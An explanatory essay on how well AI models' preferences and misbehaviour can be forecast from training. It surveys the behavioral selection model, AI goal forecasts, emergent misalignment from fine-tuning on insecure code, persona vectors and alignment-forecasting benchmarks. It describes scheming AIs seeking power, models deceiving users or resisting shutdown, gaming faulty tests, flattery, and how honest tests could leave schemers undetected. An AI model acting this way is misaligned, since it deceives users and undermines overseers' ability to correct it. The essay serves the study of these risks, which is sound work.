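An essay against pausing AI research imagines an anthropologist studying humans 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy for friends, care for children and a desire for revenge, rather than an effort to have as many babies as possible. They might have predicted that all three traits would last because inborn rewards produce them. The essay argues that because developers supply an AI's rewards, a model should end up with the obvious values, meaning those a psychologist would say it displays during training.

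Like the aliens' guess, this is a fictional forecast by someone who knew the outcome. The essay uses three traits that lasted, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use a dish that never caught on. A real anthropologist might also have noticed that everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and wrongly concluded that people would always prefer to. The same three traits also follow from a simple baseline, the assumption that people will go on wanting what they already want, which requires no theory of reward.

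The forecast is correct but too coarse to specify who will receive the empathy or what form the revenge will take. The anthropologist could hardly have foreseen that people would send money to strangers on other continents, or that governments would try to keep the peace by threatening nuclear retaliation. Revenge also shows that a predictable value isn't necessarily safe, although a developer who predicted a dangerous value could at least train against it.

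How precise a forecast must be depends on what people let the AI do. Carlsmith accepts that if a superintelligent AI pursued its own long-term goals without limit, even slightly wrong goals could produce a world that humans find worthless. A forecast as coarse as the anthropologist's would not be enough for such an AI. But he thinks developers should aim more modestly for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. Its motives could be quite odd as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Similarly, some image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

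This lowers the standard, but the anthropologist's kind of forecast still isn't enough. "People feel empathy" is true of most people most of the time, and some of them commit murder anyway. A forecast that an AI will refuse power has to hold in almost every case, including those where the AI has found a route to power that its training never ruled out. Carlsmith recognises that an AI with long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its other motives allow. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the attempt to build such an AI to fail, but he calls depending on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives extremely dangerous.

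### Learning first from human writing

Today's language models are first trained to predict vast amounts of human text, a stage with no counterpart in evolution. Carlsmith thinks this matters because it gives a model concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers start rewarding it for honest and harmless behaviour. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to work with. A model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, but a concept it already has is more likely to become part of its motives. Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has easily produced humanlike behaviour, including in situations somewhat different from those in training.

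Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people doesn't require resembling them. A model can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk, and what friends say without being friendly. They compare the model to a prisoner in a box who has to predict the conversations of two alien creatures and has trillions of examples to learn from. The prisoner would become an expert on the creatures without needing to adopt their desires.

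Training on human text could give models humanlike motives, but success at predicting that text doesn't guarantee them. The two possibilities lead to different forecasts of how models will misbehave. If models acquire human motives along with human concepts, their bad behaviour should mostly resemble what people do, and a psychologist should be able to anticipate much of it. If they merely imitate people, some should show preferences that no human has, especially when they gain options that no human writer had.

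Yudkowsky and Soares's side has cited antisemitic outbursts by chatbots, and conversations that drove users into delusion, as signs of alien drives. Critics answered that humans do these things too. Carlsmith likewise said in November 2025 that he knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had turned against people in pursuit of a truly strange goal. Models that deceived their users or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons a person could understand, such as finishing a task. He warned that this could change quickly. He also objected that worried observers count bad incidents as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but don't count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy.

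## How well AI preferences have been predicted from training

Good and bad incidents are evidence about how predictable AI preferences are only if someone said beforehand what to expect. Here an AI preference means a stable tendency to choose some things over others, whether or not the system feels anything. Like a forecast about the human taste for ice cream, a forecast of an AI preference needs a date, a specified level of detail, a statement of what the forecaster knew and a baseline to beat. AI forecasts are easier to test in one respect, because researchers can retrain a small model on new data in less than an hour and see what it prefers, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution.

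### Patterns that get themselves reinforced

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a general method for reasoning from an AI's training to its motives. It works much like evolutionary reasoning, except that the competitors are computations inside one AI:

1. An AI contains many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what it does. One of them might make a cleaning robot reach for any rubbish it sees.
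2. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores the AI's actions, strengthens the patterns that led to high scores.
3. A pattern therefore gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.
4. To predict what will drive the AI after its release, a forecaster lists possible patterns, works out how each would behave in training, and asks which would gain the most influence. The forecaster also considers how likely each pattern was to form in the first place.

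In their example, a coding agent earns reward for each test its program passes and for a score from another model that rates its work. An AI that only wants to write correct code will do well. But some tests contain mistakes, and an AI that also satisfies the faulty tests and plays up to the rating model will do better, so training favours it over the AI that the developers wanted. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

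| Motive | What the AI wants | Why it scores well in training | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high score | Scoring well is its aim | Keep doing whatever would score well |
| Scheming | Something distant, such as more paperclips in the long run | A high score gets it released, which gives it influence | Try to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrower drives | To pass the tests, please the rating model and so on | The drives add up to a high score | Depends on the drives, and may be much like its behaviour in training |

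All three motives lead to the same behaviour in training. A forecaster who starts by giving them probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% should therefore keep those probabilities after any number of perfect scores. Someone who only watched the three forest animals eat fruit would have the same problem.

Developers can learn more by creating a situation in which the motives lead to different choices. In an "honest test", they credibly promise the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A schemer has a reason to decline, because it wants the developers to release it. But a well-meaning AI would decline too, so repeating such tests could eliminate reward-seekers and leave schemers.

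A forecaster choosing between motives that fit equally well has to judge which ones training is likely to produce. There are far more distant goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. Narrow drives require less deliberation, which favours a mixture of them. A company's written description of the behaviour it wants may make the intended motive easier to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris put no numbers on these considerations, which favour different motives. They add that current models fall well short of the maximum reward. Many probably finish training without ever trying certain ways of cheating that would increase their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from human text.

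The authors also say that their model will be of little use if an AI's early lessons strongly affect what it tries later. The model's neglect of an AI's reflection on its own goals may matter more. One reader expected this reflection to be among the main influences on a powerful AI's goals. Mallen later agreed that it might even be the dominant one, and noted that culture explains much of what humans want. This concession is significant because Yudkowsky and Soares expect some of the worst oddities to appear only after an AI has reflected. For now, the model is more useful for deciding what developers should test than for predicting the results.

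### Six goals and three forecasters

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, does attach numbers. The document accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and concerns an imagined model called Agent-3, which does the work of human research engineers ten times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each gave the probability that a goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

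| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intend | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reinforced | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful things such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
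| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Kokotajlo illustrates proxies with a small network that learned to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it somewhere else, the network went past it towards that corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" had earned the same reward. Kokotajlo says that predicting which of two such goals a network will learn is more an art than a science, if that.

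Several goals can be prominent at once, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The first six rows total 260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for each of the others, so all three expected about two and a half of the six goals to be prominent, but they disagreed about which ones. Kokotajlo will score 3.3 bits more than Larsen on the reinforcement row if a model like Agent-3 turns out to pursue its own reinforcement (log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.05)), and Larsen will score 0.9 bits more if it doesn't (log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.50)).

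The forecast has a date, and the forecasters disagree with each other, but it will be hard to score because there is no agreed test for whether a goal features prominently. All three forecasters also gave at least 80% to the AI having different goals in different circumstances, which is compatible with almost any behaviour. They had worked on the same scenario and still differed tenfold about reinforcement, so the known facts about training probably don't narrow down an AI's goals much.

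### Insecure code

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model wrote insecure code, as one would predict, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting, had no such effect.

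Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. They found it by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Researchers surveyed before publication reportedly did not anticipate the result either. The accidental discovery is better evidence that the result was unexpected, because survey answers depend on which outcomes the survey describes.

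The effect appears across many topics, but not necessarily often. *Position* (2026), which argues that this kind of research needs stronger evidence, cites a similar experiment with bad code in which only 4% of answers were misaligned. Someone who expected no change outside programming would have been right about most answers but would have missed the misaligned ones, which matter more.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The team compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a "toxic persona" pattern that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data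 Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns in four other models to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, a model that learns to write treacherous code also takes on the other traits of a treacherous character.

If that is right, the result is less alien than it first seemed, and a novelist might have predicted it. But the explanation came afterwards. If the damage had stayed within programming, a theorist could have said that models, like people, can be careless at work and decent elsewhere. Several later findings also fit it poorly:

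- Training on odd aesthetic preferences, with nothing malicious in the data, also produced misaligned answers. *Position* counted 54 among 918 coherent answers, or about 6%.
- Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The content stayed the same, but changes of format like these cut the effect by about half on average.
- They also took the internal pattern that separates misaligned from normal answers in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model then misbehaved more.
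- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers.

Li and colleagues propose instead that bad behaviour spreads to questions that the original model already represents as similar to the training data. They measured how far each question was from the training data in the original model's representations, then had another model rate how evil the trained model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that more distant questions always drew less evil answers.

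This is a strong relationship, and a forecaster could measure the distances before training. However, the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes a lot of noise, and reported results from the layer of each network that worked best. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports readings taken before training that predicted which answers would move, but a reading for one dataset predicted the effects of another nearly as well. Such readings may mostly identify questions on which a model is easy to sway.

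Forecasters also have to decide whether to predict a model's overall rate of bad behaviour or the rate of each kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways. A forecast of a 5% overall rate could therefore be correct without identifying which behaviour needs watching.

### Pictures of static

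A 2026 study by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, found unexpected preferences in AI models. The study covered 56 models and measured "functional wellbeing", the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad (Gioino 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*).

Richard Ren and colleagues made models choose between pairs of experiences, such as helping someone write a medical school acceptance letter or helping them fabricate an insurance claim. From many of these choices, they calculated a preference score for each experience. They then searched for the inputs a model would prefer most, using only its forced choices. For images, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel slightly to increase the model's preference for the image.

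The optimised images in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* look like coloured static to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, the researchers had a model rank 30 images together with 644 written descriptions. The model ranked the optimised images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and an end to world hunger.

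The preference also showed up in measures that the search had not used. A model's rating of its own state rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and its writing became more cheerful. In another test, models chose 100 times among four unlabelled options, each leading to a different kind of image. Three models chose the optimised images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. These results show that what a model prefers most can be unlike anything its developers had in mind, and that the preference doesn't depend on how the researchers phrased one question.

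This supports the premise of Yudkowsky and Soares that a mechanism may respond most strongly to something unlike anything in its past. Computer scientists had shown in 2013 that changes too small for people to see can completely mislead an image classifier, so it was foreseeable that a search for the picture a model responds to most strongly was quite likely to end in something meaningless to people. But knowing how models are trained in general would not have been enough to predict the details of that picture, because an image made for one model has little or no effect on another.

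It is less clear what the models prefer. If a model mistakes the static for kittens and babies, its preference is ordinary, and the error is in how it identifies the image. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls such preferences alien to human values, but the text that one model liked best describes warm sunlight, fresh bread, children's laughter and a loved one's hand. Most people would like those things too, although it is strange that they rank so high.

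A forced choice also doesn't show how much the ranking matters, because the model has to pick something. A model that picks a picture over a sentence about curing cancer wouldn't necessarily let people die to see the picture. The Center reports that models chose an optimised text over saving a human life, but only in contrived settings.

Training could also explain many of the responses. Developers reward models for sounding pleased when users thank them and for resisting attempts to make them break their rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored such attempts at −1.63, lower than conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34. Someone who knew how developers train models might have predicted the negative score for these attempts, but probably not that it would be the lower of the two.

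The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is still unclear whether such systems have any welfare, and whether they express feelings or play a character who has them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes more modest tests that don't address consciousness. Two of them check whether different measures of a state agree, and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The images do fairly well on both.

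### Flattery and other traits

Some forecasts have come true. Writers on AI safety expected that models trained on human approval would flatter people, and researchers later found that they do. The reasoning was simple, because if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will strengthen whatever produces agreement. But common sense could have produced the same forecast, since staff paid by customer ratings also have a reason to flatter customers. The forecast was also coarse, like the forecast that people would enjoy new sweet foods. The writers didn't predict which models would flatter people most, or about what.

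In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which allow finer forecasts. To build one for flattery, researchers take the average difference between a model's internal activity when it flatters and when it doesn't. They can then measure how strongly the model's activity points in that direction when it processes the answers in a training set, and use this to estimate how much training on those answers would change how much the model flatters.

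*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested persona vectors and several competing methods on a harder problem. The researchers took values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, and trained copies of four models on 49 of those values, one value per copy. They then measured how each copy's behaviour changed on 66 values. Training on one value often affected others in unexpected ways. The paper cites earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

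The best forecasts came from the group of methods that use the untrained model's internal activity, which includes persona vectors. Their rank correlation with the real effects was 0.45. The baseline, comparing only the written descriptions of the values, would have scored 0.05. Even a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

### How far training spreads

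Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that good behaviour sometimes carries over to situations unlike those in training. They trained older versions of the company's model, Claude, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

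Seven months later, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalize and others don't. But forecasters still have no simple rule, because assuming that narrow training has narrow effects would have led them to the wrong prediction about the insecure code and the right one about much of the character training.

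Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more regularity in how bad behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models did the same on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

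Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Researchers estimate α and β from models they have already trained. For flattery, the two rates are nearly equal along the line, so a model that flatters people in 70% of its answers to legal questions should flatter them in about 70% of its answers to financial ones. The team also left out one model, fitted the lines to the others, and predicted the omitted model's results. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers.

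A few models departed from the pattern. In one, unsafe advice on extreme sports spread to medicine much less than in the other four. The slope also depends on which layers the researchers train. Unsafe behaviour generally spread less when they trained only the last three, which gives developers some control over it.

These forecasts are good, but Mukherjee and colleagues can make them only after training the model and measuring its behaviour on one subject, which they then use to predict its behaviour on the next. Similarly, Pope can predict a person's liking for ice cream only after the first mouthful.

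### Forecasts made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test that comes closer to meeting the four requirements. It has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models and 32 datasets, about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will clearly increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. To imitate real forecasting, the researchers kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets out of the forecaster's own training.

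Simply asking leading AI models for a forecast worked badly. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

The researchers' own system scored 0.80. It has an AI read a sample of the training data and judge how deliberately and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines those judgments with how often the same misbehaviour followed training on other datasets and how often the untrained model already chose the bad answer. The system makes its forecasts without examining the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models whose internals are secret.

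Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases. Forecasting 22% every time would give an average squared error of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. This is a modest improvement on a narrow test, which uses datasets of only 1,000 examples and scores the models on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, the models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

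Reading the data can't work if the cause is invisible to readers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used training sets designed to give a model a favourite animal, leader or place, although people and AI systems had filtered out everything that seemed related to it. Searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge it both failed to detect any of the preferences. The researchers then ran the untrained model on the data, averaged its internal activity, and added a multiple of that average while they asked the model what its favourites were. The answers were their forecast of what training would do:

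| Favourite | Chosen before training | Forecast | Chosen after training | Gain over predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | +0.13 bits |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | +0.03 bits |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | +1.20 bits |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | −0.49 bits |

The last column gives the average score per answer, relative to a baseline forecast that the model will keep its old favourites. The forecasts for pandas and the UK were nearly right but improved little on the baseline, because training changed those preferences much less than the one for Reagan. The forecast for Reagan improved on the baseline the most, although it missed most of the change, and a perfect forecast would have gained 3.2 bits. Training on data meant to increase the preference for New York almost eliminated it, and the forecast got the direction wrong.

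The comparison also makes the method look better than it is. The researchers tried several multiples of the average activity and reported the one that gave the best result, so the first three successes were partly fitted to outcomes they already knew. A developer predicting the effect of a new dataset would have to choose the multiple before seeing the results of training.
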